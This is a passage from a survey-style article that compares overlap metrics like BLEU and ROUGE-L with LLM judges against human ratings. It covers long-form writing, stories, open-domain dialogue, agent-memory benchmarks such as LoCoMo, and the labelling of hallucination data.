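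References raise the average from 0.53 to 0.59 on the tasks that have them, but about three quarters of that gain comes from the reasoning task, where the judge can compare a final answer with an answer key. The average gain on the other five rows with references is 0.02. Rubrics have mixed effects even within the scientific survey dataset, where they help judges assess structure but hurt their assessment of content. Giving the judge both a reference and a rubric produced a slightly lower average than giving it the reference alone.

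The choice of judge can reverse the result. When judges ranked the content of scientific surveys with a reference in the prompt, the Spearman correlation with experts was 0.82 for Qwen3-32B without its thinking mode and −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini. The order of the texts also affects the verdict. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 gave contradictory verdicts on 11% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 79%. Length alone does not explain the errors, because accuracy fell with length on the surveys, the reasoning task and one set of reports, but not on creative writing.

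Some benchmarks for long texts don't check their judge against human ratings. One is *LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which models write papers, blog posts and Wikipedia articles whose originals exceed 2,000 words. To validate the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, the researchers replaced sections of generated papers with sections from other generated texts. The overall score fell from 82 to 79 when they replaced 10% of the sections, and to 61 when they replaced 90%. The judge therefore gives clearly lower scores to severely damaged papers, but ROUGE-L would probably fall too, since sections from another paper lack the reference's terms. A second judge, GPT-4o, gave broadly similar results, but the two models could share the same errors.

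### Stories

*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) compared BLEU, ROUGE and LLM judges with human ratings of 1,056 stories. The ratings covered relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. For BLEU and ROUGE, the reference was a human story written from the same prompt. The judges were ChatGPT and three open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, all long outdated.

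At the system level, the LLM judges' scores correlated very highly with human ratings, and the judges outperformed the other automatic measures. On individual stories, the judges' correlations with human ratings were only weak to moderate. Chhun and colleagues calculated these story-level correlations across all the stories instead of within each prompt, reasoning that two stories from the same prompt need not be similar. Adding detailed grading guidelines did not reliably improve the judges, and their explanations often didn't refer to anything in the story.

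The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) also finds, in later work, that LLM judges rank story generators well but individual stories poorly. A newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, did somewhat better in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026). Its scores on 200 stories had an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 with the median of three human raters. A typical rater's correlation with the median of the other two was 0.40, but a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two and so easier to match.

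An LLM judge can also give every text the maximum score, which makes a correlation impossible to calculate. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), some of the judge's scores were at the maximum for every story written by an LLM, so the researchers had to leave them out of the correlations. Of the remaining scores for those stories, only a measure of semantic diversity had a correlation with human ratings above 0.2 in absolute value, and that correlation was negative.

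These stories are far shorter than the outputs in LongJudgeBench. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) reports an average of 375 tokens for the stories in Chhun and colleagues' dataset. Yang and Jin studied 600 new novels averaging 121,000 tokens and compared judges' scores with the novels' average Goodreads ratings. Judging each chapter and averaging the scores, or judging a summary of the whole book, worked better than updating one verdict chapter by chapter. Commercial models gave noticeably different scores to the same book from run to run, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs. An 8-billion-parameter model they trained on readers' reviews agreed with the ratings better than GPT-4o did.

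Some story research aims for low overlap scores. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) uses BLEU and ROUGE-L to detect a lack of variety. Its human raters preferred more varied stories, so their ratings rose as overlap fell and as the LLM judge's score rose. Across six standard ways of sampling text from a small Llama model, ROUGE-L and the judge's score have a Spearman correlation of −0.77. Six settings are too few to establish the relation, but the correlation should be negative here if both scores work.

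### Reading a disagreement

On individual HelloBench summaries, ROUGE-L correlates with human scores at −0.06, and HelloEval correlates with them at 0.32. If both figures held for the same texts, the correlation between ROUGE-L and HelloEval could be anywhere from −0.96 to 0.93, and it would be near zero if their errors were unrelated. If ROUGE-L carried no information about quality, it would fall half the time when the judge's score rose. A paper that reports this pattern therefore gives little reason to doubt the judge, and no reason to trust it.

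A disagreement between the scores is still useful because it suggests that the outputs changed in a way only one score reflects. A new method may produce longer texts, use less of the source's wording, or organise the material differently from the reference. Comparing lengths and reading the outputs where the scores differ most can show which of these happened and whether it was an improvement.

Agreement between BLEU and an LLM judge is most informative when both scores fall sharply. When Que and colleagues asked GPT-4o for at least 16,000 words, it wrote 1,368 on average, and its HelloEval score fell from 48 to −137 on a scale from −300 to 100. The task had no reference texts, but with a 16,000-word reference, BLEU's brevity penalty would have multiplied the BLEU score by about 0.00002.

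A rise in both scores is harder to interpret. In one LongJudgeBench case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The 12,000-token answer covered the software's general commands at length but addressed the actual problem in only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max graded it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. An overlap metric would probably have given it a high score too, since the answer was full of the subject's vocabulary.

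## Replies in open conversation

A remark in conversation, like a story prompt, can be answered in many ways. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply rejects the idea and asks for something active, while a model's reply accepts it and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies make sense, but they share no words, so the model's reply scores zero on ROUGE-L and BLEU-1. A metric that recognises paraphrases wouldn't help, because the replies also differ in meaning.

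Short replies make the scores noisier. If two ten-word replies share only the word "I", BLEU-1 is 0.10, and a second chance match doubles it. Even so, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) found that BLEU was the most common automatic metric in conference papers on dialogue from 2020 to 2025.

### Twitter and Ubuntu conversations

Liu, Lowe and colleagues tested overlap metrics on casual Twitter chat and technical conversations about Ubuntu, an operating system. They took 20 conversations from each source and collected five possible next replies for each: a random line from elsewhere in the data, three replies from models, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department graded the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded the grades of two who agreed poorly with the rest. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation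 with the average grade.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies per source, a correlation has to exceed about 0.20 to be distinguishable from zero. ROUGE-L and BLEU-1 fall below that on both sources, as does every overlap metric on Ubuntu. The test should have been easy, because the replies ranged from random lines to human answers and the volunteers agreed closely about which were good.

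BLEU-2, which also counts word pairs, does better on Twitter, but much of its advantage seems to come from punctuation and very common words, which carry little meaning. When the researchers removed these, its correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20. The Twitter results for BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 are due to smoothing. All but four replies had a BLEU-4 of practically zero, so their ranking depended on shorter matches.

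Length also affected BLEU-1 scores more than human ratings. Twitter replies close to the reference in length had an average BLEU-1 of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for those that differed by more than about six words. The volunteers rated the two groups almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57.

The models in this study are long obsolete, but replacing them with better ones would not make the reference any less arbitrary.

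### Adding more human replies

More references should help if the trouble is that one reference covers only one possible reply. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019), using DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. They paid crowd workers to write four more replies at each of 6,740 points in the test conversations. In a quality check, other workers found 92% of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals.

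The researchers then took 100 of these points and collected five replies to each, four from models and one from a person. Crowd workers rated how appropriate each reply was. When there are several references, a reply is scored against the closest one. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
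| BLEU-3 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |

None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero with one reference, but all of them are with five. Even so, a correlation of 0.22 leaves over 95% of the variation in the ranks unexplained. Collecting more reference replies would not have raised it much further, since the benefit grew quickly up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight.

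In one example of this gain, a restaurant customer asks for the check, and a model replies that it will grab it and be right back. Raters gave this reply full marks, but its BLEU-2 was 0.03 because the original reference reply asked how the meal was. A new reference, "i 'll be right back with it", raised the score to 0.33.

Extra references also corrected a ranking. With one reference, human replies had a lower average ROUGE-L (0.168) than replies from three of the four models, the best of which scored 0.209. With several references, human replies ranked first, at 0.350 against 0.304 for the best model. Part of that lead may be artificial, because a single worker wrote all four new replies, including the one being scored. That reply may therefore resemble its references in style, although the instructions asked for diverse replies.

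Chang and colleagues gained much less from extra references when they scored chatbot answers with BLEU. A request to a chatbot usually determines most of what a good answer must contain, so one strong reference already covers much of it.

### Topical-Chat and the effect of a given fact

Overlap metrics do better on Topical-Chat, a set of conversations in which speakers discuss facts they have been given. For *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) collected the human ratings that later studies use. Three dialogue researchers rated six replies to each of 60 conversations. Four of the six came from one small model run with different sampling settings, one was the original human reply, and one was a new human reply written for the study. The original reply serves as the reference, which leaves 300 replies to score.

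In *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) calculated how overlap metrics correlate with four of the ratings, and Liu, Iter and colleagues later did the same for their G-Eval judge. Coherence here means the reply continues the conversation sensibly, and groundedness means it uses the given fact. The figures are Spearman correlations, and the last column shows how well pairs of human raters agreed.

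| Rating | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | G-Eval with GPT-4 | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.133 | 0.175 | 0.146 | 0.565 | 0.487 |
| Coherence | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.203 | 0.605 | 0.560 |
| Engagingness | 0.334 | 0.316 | 0.300 | 0.631 | 0.581 |
| Groundedness | 0.303 | 0.310 | 0.327 | 0.551 | 0.709 |

The judge leads on every rating. Its lead is narrowest on groundedness, the only rating where its scores match human scores less closely than the human raters' scores match each other. Its closer match on the other three is partly due to comparing its scores with an average of three raters. G-Eval did almost as well with GPT-3.5 as with GPT-4, averaging 0.585 against 0.588. UniEval, the smaller trained model that Zhong and colleagues introduced, averaged 0.577 in their own test. The G-Eval paper lists UniEval at only 0.417, which makes the judge's advantage look much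 larger.

The overlap metrics reach about 0.3 on engagingness and groundedness, well above what the Twitter study suggests for ROUGE-L and BLEU-1. The way the data were made may explain this. A program picked the fact that best matched the original human reply and gave it to the model, so the reference usually contains that fact, and a reply that uses it will repeat some of the same names and terms. Using the fact also helps a reply's engagingness rating, because raters were instructed to give top marks to a reply that "presents an interesting fact".

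Results on PersonaChat, Mehri and Eskenazi's other dataset, suggest that a given text helps only if it steers the reply and the reference towards the same content. Each speaker in PersonaChat receives a persona, a short list of statements about themselves. A good reply can draw on a different statement from the one used in the reference, or on none. ROUGE-L's correlation with the use of the given text was about 0.07 on this dataset, and its correlation with interest was −0.14. For overall quality, ROUGE-L and BLEU-1 both had correlations of about 0.28 on Topical-Chat and no more than 0.07 on PersonaChat. The models also differed between the two datasets, so the type of text may not be the only cause.

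Even on Topical-Chat, a meaningless reply can score higher than a dialogue model's replies. Mehri and Eskenazi answered every remark with the ten most common tokens in the dataset, a string of punctuation and words like "the" and "it". This string got a token F1 of 25.6 out of 100, 3.6 points higher than the model published with the dataset.

Correlations are higher when scores are averaged by system, but they are weak evidence of agreement here because a metric can get a high correlation just by scoring the human replies well above the model's. ROUGE-L's system-level Pearson correlation with overall quality on Topical-Chat is 0.81. The four versions of the model have average ratings between 2.29 and 2.76 out of 5, while the newly written human replies average 4.80.

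### Overlap and judge scores for the same replies

Most dialogue studies report how each evaluation method correlates with human judgments, but not how the methods correlate with each other. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) is an exception. It re-examines LAPDOG, a system that retrieves short stories to enrich a speaker's persona. LAPDOG's training rewarded overlap with the reference. For 20 conversations, Zhang and Traum collected replies from LAPDOG, a baseline without the stories, and the original speaker. Two people and two LLMs, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rated every reply from 1 to 5.

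The table gives Pearson correlations between the ratings and the overlap metrics, averaged over the two systems.

| Rater | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| First person | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Second person | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

In open conversation, ROUGE-L barely predicts either judge's scores, whereas on German law exams ROUGE and the judge had a correlation of up to 0.69. But with only 20 replies from each system, a true correlation of 0.4 between ROUGE-L and o1 would still be compatible with the result.

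Zhang and Traum report correlations of 0.29 to 0.54 between a person's ratings and an LLM judge's. These are moderate, although they describe the agreement as very high. The two people correlate with each other at 0.44, so the judges are about as close to a person as another person is. This is a fair argument for using the judges, but the agreement between the two people is a loose standard.

The study also shows how a data error can go unnoticed when overlap is the only measure. LAPDOG's original code dropped some conversation turns and assigned others to the wrong speaker. On these damaged conversations, LAPDOG had a higher ROUGE-L than the baseline. After Zhang and Traum retrained both systems on the full conversations, the baseline led on ROUGE-L (19.8 against 19.3) and BLEU, and LAPDOG led only on token F1. People and LLM judges also rated the baseline slightly higher, but those differences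 were not statistically significant.

### Where current judges stand

LLM judges from 2025 and 2026 agree closely with people when the grading question is specific. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), people and LLMs checked replies from spoken conversations against written rubrics. Over 1,712 grades, Cohen's κ between judge and human ranged from 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.87 for o4-mini.

LLM judges agree with human raters much less on qualities that are harder to define. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge on 50 samples from DailyDialog. Its correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information, but only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, even after extensive work on the prompt. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which covers emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, GPT-4o's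 correlation with human ratings was lowest for the quality of ethical guidance, at 0.34. The three human annotators used the same rubric as GPT-4o.

The weakest results come from *StoryMI* (2026), a study of generated therapy conversations. The LLM judges' scores had correlations with human ratings of 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress, but below 0.10 in absolute value for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapeutic method. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the weak correlation on adherence, because their κ on that criterion was 0.79.

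A 2023 judge reached 0.57 for naturalness and 0.61 for coherence on Topical-Chat, while newer judges are near zero on the same qualities. Differences in the replies probably explain much of this gap. Raters found only about half of the Topical-Chat model's replies understandable, so a judge could do well by spotting nonsense, which current models rarely write. Yang and colleagues see the same split across the wider literature, where judges match people's ratings of overall quality better than their ratings of narrow criteria such as fluency.

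Whole conversations pose an extra problem for overlap metrics because, once a system's reply departs from the reference, the other speaker's next remark changes too and the rest of the reference no longer applies. A judge can still read the whole exchange, but its agreement with human ratings varies widely between datasets. *Open-Domain Text Evaluation via Contrastive Distribution Methods* (2023) ran G-Eval with GPT-4 on whole dialogues and found a correlation of 0.72 with human coherence ratings on one dataset and 0.28 on another.

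More recent correlations between LLM judges and people can be high for long exchanges. *MultiTalk* (2026) compared the two on 100 samples of spoken conversation with several participants and found Spearman correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.73 to 0.77 for Qwen3.5-27B, depending on the group of criteria. The samples came from five models, so some of this agreement may reflect differences between the models. *StoryMI* also graded whole conversations, so length alone can't determine whether a judge succeeds.

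Two judges can also agree without either having been checked against people. In *From What to Respond to When to Respond* (2025), GPT-4o's scores were 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than a second judge's on every criterion. The two still ranked the systems almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.88 for both single replies and whole conversations. Researchers could therefore change judges and keep nearly the same ranking, but they couldn't compare absolute scores from different judges.

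## Questions about long conversations: agent memory on LoCoMo

Unlike an open remark, a question about what someone said last month usually has one right answer. Researchers use such questions to test agent memory, which is software that stores information from past conversations outside a language model's prompt and retrieves it when needed. The usual benchmark is LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024), which consists of ten two-person conversations. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin et al., 2026) reports that a conversation averages 588 turns over 27 sessions and comes with about 200 questions. Single-hop questions need information from one session, multi-hop questions combine several sessions, temporal questions concern dates, and open-domain questions also require outside knowledge.

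LoCoMo tests long input rather than long-form generation. A conversation runs to 20,000 tokens or more, but the reference answer is often just a date, a name or a short phrase, so the results provide little evidence about essays or reports. They matter here because papers on agent memory often report BLEU-1 alongside an LLM judge's score. The 2025 paper on the memory system Mem0 reports token F1, BLEU-1 and the score from an LLM judge that labels each answer correct or wrong. Wu and colleagues use the same three scores, as does *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026).

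Short gold answers make both overlap scores very sensitive to length. Suppose the gold answer has g words, and a system gives a correct answer of n words that contains all of them. Recall is then 1 and there is no brevity penalty, so

BLEU-1 = g / n

token F1 = 2g / (n + g)

If the gold answer is "2" and the system replies with a correct 25-word sentence that includes it, BLEU-1 is 0.04 and F1 is 0.077. Among answers that contain the whole gold answer, the two scores measure only length, and each can be calculated from the other, so reporting both adds little. Across the 12 memory methods that Wu and colleagues tested with their smaller model, F1 and BLEU-1 have a Spearman correlation of 0.99.

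### Six systems and three judge prompts

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, ranked six memory systems on LoCoMo by token F1 and by a GPT-4o-mini judge. They ran the judge with three prompts, each adapted from the paper on one of the systems. The MAGMA prompt uses a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The Nemori prompt uses a verdict of correct or wrong and instructs the judge to be generous. The SimpleMem prompt accepts answers that preserve the core fact and allows dates to be off by a day or two.

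| System | Token F1 | Judge, MAGMA prompt | Judge, Nemori prompt | Judge, SimpleMem prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 0.502 | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.649 |
| MAGMA | 0.467 | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.665 |
| MemoryOS | 0.413 | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| SimpleMem | 0.268 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| A-Mem | 0.116 | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.482 |
| MemSkill | 0.082 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.127 |

F1 and the judge rank the systems in Jiang and colleagues' table in largely the same order, although Jiang and colleagues see "a significant disconnect" between the two. Spearman's ρ is 0.89 with the MAGMA and SimpleMem prompts and 0.94 with the Nemori prompt. With the MAGMA prompt, Kendall's τ is 0.73, because 13 of the 15 pairs of systems are in the same order. The other two pairs are neighbours in the ranking, Nemori and MAGMA at the top and SimpleMem and A-Mem lower down. With the Nemori prompt, only SimpleMem and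 A-Mem change places.

Jiang and colleagues describe the judge's rankings as highly consistent across prompts. But the rankings from the MAGMA and Nemori prompts correlate at 0.94, the same as the rankings from F1 and the Nemori prompt. By this measure, replacing the judge with F1 can change the ranking as little as changing the judge's prompt does.

The reversal at the top is weak evidence against F1, because Nemori and MAGMA each rank first with their own prompt. With the SimpleMem prompt, MAGMA leads by only 0.016. Several of the researchers developed MAGMA, which is another reason not to treat its first place as settled.

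F1 and the judge disagree on A-Mem. SimpleMem's F1 is more than twice A-Mem's, but the judge gives A-Mem 0.48 and SimpleMem 0.29. A-Mem's judge score is also fairly close to that of MemoryOS, whose F1 is more than three times as high. Rank correlations don't reflect the size of these gaps. Pearson's r between F1 and the judge with the MAGMA prompt is 0.79 over all six systems and 0.95 without A-Mem.

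Jiang and colleagues say A-Mem's F1 is low because it tends to put answers in its own words, but long answers could also lower F1. With the SimpleMem prompt, the judge passed 48% of A-Mem's answers. If the rest had an F1 of zero, the passing answers averaged about 0.24, roughly the score of an answer that contains the gold answer but is seven times as long. The paper has examples of both causes. "2 PM" scores zero against "14:00", and "The total duration was 18 days" scores 0.50 against "18 days". But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate types of failure, so they don't show how often each type occurs.

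Six systems are enough to show that F1 and the judge are related on this benchmark, but not how closely. Only 20 of the 720 possible rankings of six systems reverse two or fewer pairs relative to a given ranking, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about 3% of the time. But most of the agreement comes from easy comparisons, because Nemori, MAGMA and MemoryOS beat the other three systems on every score, which accounts for nine of the 15 pairs. With the MAGMA prompt, F1 and the judge agree on four of the other six pairs, compared with an average of three expected by chance.

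### Shortening the answers before scoring

Wu and colleagues tried to remove the effect of answer length by having a language model cut every answer down to its essential information before they computed F1 and BLEU-1. The official versions of memory systems use different answer prompts, so one system may reply with a phrase and another with a full sentence.

One LoCoMo question asks when Caroline went to a support group, and the gold answer is "7 May 2023". The table shows the scores of three possible answers. The short correct answer doesn't get a perfect score because punctuation marks count as tokens here.

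| Answer | Correct? | Token F1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023. | Yes | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| May 7, 2023 | Yes | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 8 May 2023 | No | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Without shortening, the wrong date scores higher than the correct sentence on both metrics. Shortening reverses this, but the wrong date still scores 0.67 because two of its three words match. Shortening corrects the penalty for extra words but doesn't lower the scores of wrong answers that resemble the right one.

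The next table shows the effect on six methods, all using the language model Qwen3.5-9B. Scores are out of 100, and the last column is the percentage of answers that a GPT-5.4-mini judge marked correct.

| Method | F1 before | F1 after | BLEU-1 before | BLEU-1 after | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 35.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 77.8 |
| MemTree | 35.4 | 38.5 | 29.9 | 31.0 | 72.9 |
| LightMem | 29.9 | 34.7 | 24.8 | 28.2 | 66.6 |
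| MemoryOS | 35.7 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 29.9 | 64.4 |
| Mem0 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 25.3 | 28.8 | 62.9 |
| A-Mem | 26.9 | 27.6 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 52.2 |

Shortening the answers raised Zep's F1 by 7.0 points and A-Mem's by only 0.7, although the information in the answers was meant to stay the same. Before shortening, Zep, MemTree and MemoryOS were within 0.6 points of each other on F1. Afterwards, Zep led MemoryOS by 5.5 points, which fits the judge's large preference for Zep much better. The Spearman correlation between F1 and the judge rose from 0.71 to 0.94. BLEU-1's correlation stayed at 0.83 because shortening did not change its ranking of the six methods. With so few methods, a couple of swaps in rank account for the whole increase in F1's correlation.

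A-Mem's answers can't have been very wordy in this experiment, since shortening them barely changed the score. Before shortening, A-Mem's F1 was 26.9, more than twice what Jiang and colleagues found. The low score in their study therefore reflects the setup, including the language model and the answer prompt, as well as how A-Mem stores memories.

Shortening the answers makes the overlap score depend on a language model too. If that model drops a necessary qualifier or keeps the wrong part of an answer, F1 and BLEU-1 change for reasons unrelated to memory.

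### Twelve methods and four types of question

Across all 12 methods, the Spearman correlation between BLEU-1 after shortening and the judge's scores is 0.93 with Qwen3.5-9B but only 0.66 with the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Part of this drop comes from an apparent error in the published table. MemTree's overall judge accuracy with the smaller model, 72.9%, is higher than its accuracy on any of the four question types, which is impossible for an average. Weighting the question types as in the other rows gives about 67% with the smaller model and 71% with the larger one. After this correction, the correlation is still 0.93 with the smaller model and rises to 0.76 with the larger one.

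With the larger model, most of the remaining disagreement between BLEU-1 and the judge involves MemGAS and LightMem. MemGAS has the higher BLEU-1 (36.4 against 32.6), while LightMem has the higher judge accuracy (71.8% against 68.1%). On single-hop questions, which make up over half the total, MemGAS leads by 11.5 points on BLEU-1 but only 4.0 on accuracy. On temporal questions, LightMem leads by 22.7 points on BLEU-1 and 40.2 on accuracy. A given lead in BLEU-1 can therefore correspond to very different leads in accuracy, and which method ranks higher overall depends on the mix of question types.

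BLEU-1 and the judge also disagree within a single method. With the smaller model, Zep's BLEU-1 is 43.0 on single-hop questions and 28.1 on multi-hop ones, but the judge marks slightly more of its multi-hop answers correct (84.4% against 81.2%). Multi-hop gold answers often combine several items, so a system's wording has more ways to differ from them. A generous judge may also accept an answer that includes only some of the items.

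Wu and colleagues treat the judge as a supplement to F1 and BLEU-1 because its verdicts depend on the model and the prompt, but Jiang and colleagues recommend the judge as more reliable. Which of them is right depends partly on how often the judge makes mistakes on this benchmark.

### Faulty gold answers and faulty verdicts

Some of the judge's mistakes come from errors in the gold answers. For *LazyMem* (2026), three expert annotators checked every verdict the judge gave on 314 LoCoMo questions. They found 19 questions (6%) whose gold answer was wrong. These answers named the wrong person, gave an incorrect date or made a claim about time that the conversation didn't support. A system that answers such a question correctly will probably lose credit on F1, BLEU-1 and the judge's score.

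*Mnemosyne* (2025) gives examples from another memory system's answers. The judge rejected "Mechanical Engineering" as an answer, although the researchers saw a clear argument for it in the conversation. It also rejected personality traits that someone could infer from sessions the gold answer did not draw on. After reading several rejected answers to open-domain questions, the researchers concluded that many were valid and some were better than the gold answers. However, they were reviewing their own system's rejected answers, so they could find judging errors that had lowered its score, but not wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

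The *LazyMem* audit also covered answers the judge had accepted. For LazyMem itself, the only judge errors the annotators found on LoCoMo were correct answers marked wrong. Correcting the verdicts for all methods did not change the paper's main conclusion, because both versions of LazyMem stayed ahead of every competitor that had to find its own evidence.

Judges are less reliable when they can award partial credit. For *A-TMA* (2026), a person checked 50 LoCoMo answers that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled correct, partially correct or incorrect. The person's labels matched the model's on 72% of the answers, with a Cohen's κ of 0.58. With 50 answers, the true rate could be from about 58% to 83%. Most disagreements were about whether an answer deserved partial credit, especially when it used a relative time such as "last week" or left out a required detail. When the researchers merged "correct"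 and "partially correct" and added 50 answers from another benchmark, agreement rose to 93% and κ to 0.85.

A judge can also reject a correct answer even when the gold answer is right. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user says that Pluto is officially a dwarf planet but that their astronomy course still classes it as a planet. The question asks how the user categorises Pluto in the course. The system answers "planet", which matches the gold answer, but the judge uses its own knowledge instead and marks the answer wrong because Pluto is a dwarf planet.

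The prompts also make errors in the other direction more likely. Wu and colleagues tell the judge to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the gold answer. Taken literally, this would let through many wrong answers, such as the name of the wrong restaurant. For dates, they do require the same date or period. The SimpleMem prompt is looser about dates and would allow the judge to accept "8 May 2023" for "7 May 2023", the same wrong answer Wu and colleagues used to show a flaw in F1 and BLEU-1.

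*RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark for conversational memory, counts such errors. DeepSeek-R1, acting as the judge, made mistakes on 6.2% of 1,543 questions. It marked 21 wrong answers as correct and another 11 as over-informative rather than wrong, but marked only one correct answer as wrong. These errors favour systems that give confident wrong answers over systems that admit they don't know. The rates may not hold for LoCoMo, which has different questions and uses different judges and prompts.

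### When the top places change

BLEU-1 can agree with the judge overall but not among the best systems, which are the ones a new paper usually has to beat. Yehia and colleagues compared nine methods on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions in the four categories, with GPT-4.1-mini writing the answers and GPT-4o-mini judging them. Across all nine methods, BLEU-1 and the judge have a Spearman correlation of 0.83. The table shows the four methods the judge rated highest. Full context means the model receives the entire conversation and uses no memory system.

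| Method | Judge, all questions | BLEU-1, all questions | Judge, temporal | BLEU-1, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem++ | 81.5 | 44.2 | 81.4 | 33.5 |
| Full context | 80.6 | 45.0 | 74.2 | 40.0 |
| Mem++ with a graph of entities | 80.4 | 44.3 | 81.1 | 33.6 |
| Nemori | 79.4 | 45.6 | 77.6 | 50.2 |

Mem++ has the highest judge score of the four methods and the lowest BLEU-1, while Nemori has the lowest judge score and the highest BLEU-1. The two scores give the same order for only one of the six pairs of methods. The differences are small, at 2.1 points for the judge and 1.4 for BLEU-1. With 1,540 questions, each judge score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order could partly be due to chance.

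Nemori leads Mem++ on BLEU-1 only because of the temporal questions, where it is 16.7 points ahead. Mem++ scores higher on each of the other three types. When Yehia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4.1-mini to write the answers, Mem++'s BLEU-1 on temporal questions rose from 33.5 to 46.5, level with Nemori's, but its judge score on them fell from 81.4 to 76.9. The memory system was the same in both cases, so a likely explanation is that GPT-4.1-mini phrased dates differently from the gold answers. Yehia and colleagues also attribute the gap to phrasing. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, Mem++ beats Nemori overall on both BLEU-1 and judge score.

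Differences in procedure may have contributed too. Yehia and colleagues took the scores for Nemori and the other baselines from the 2025 Nemori paper instead of rerunning those systems. If the two teams used different answer prompts, the resulting difference in style would affect BLEU-1 scores even if both systems had remembered the same facts.

*Where to Look and What to Use* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider comparison, covering 14 methods with GPT-4o as the judge. Its main results use token F1 instead of BLEU-1. The paper's own system, MemLoc, ranks first on both scores, and the Spearman correlation between F1 and judge scores across all 14 methods is 0.77. Lower in the rankings, the two scores sometimes conflict sharply. Memory-R1 has the lowest F1 (5.5) but ranks ninth with the judge, which accepts 38.1% of its answers. RAPTOR has a higher F1 (14.6), but the judge accepts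 only 31.7% of its answers.

Which memory system ranks higher can depend more on the paper than on the score used. Jiang and colleagues found A-Mem better than MemSkill on both F1 and the LLM judge, with judge scores of 0.48 and 0.22 under the MAGMA prompt. Wang and colleagues found the opposite on both, with judge scores of 47.2% for MemSkill and 40.8% for A-Mem. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in both studies.

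Even scores for the full-context baseline, which uses no memory system, vary widely between papers. With GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 12.2 and a judge score of 33.4%, while Yehia and colleagues list 46.2 and 72.3%. LoCoMo has about 450 questions beyond the 1,540 that Yehia and colleagues count, but even if Wang and colleagues included all of these and the model got every one wrong, 72.3% would fall only to about 56%. The rest of the gap must come from differences such as the answer prompt, the judge and its instructions.

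## Labelling hallucinations by ROUGE-L or by a judge

Papers on agent memory report overlap scores and judge verdicts as results, while research on hallucination detection uses them to label the test data. A hallucination here is a fluent answer that is factually wrong. A detector scores how likely each answer is to be a hallucination, usually from signs of the model's uncertainty. To test a detector, researchers must know which answers are wrong, and many have labelled an answer correct if its ROUGE-L against a short gold answer reached a threshold.

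The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.50 and perfect detection gives 1. Changing the labels changes the AUROC, even though the detector is the same.

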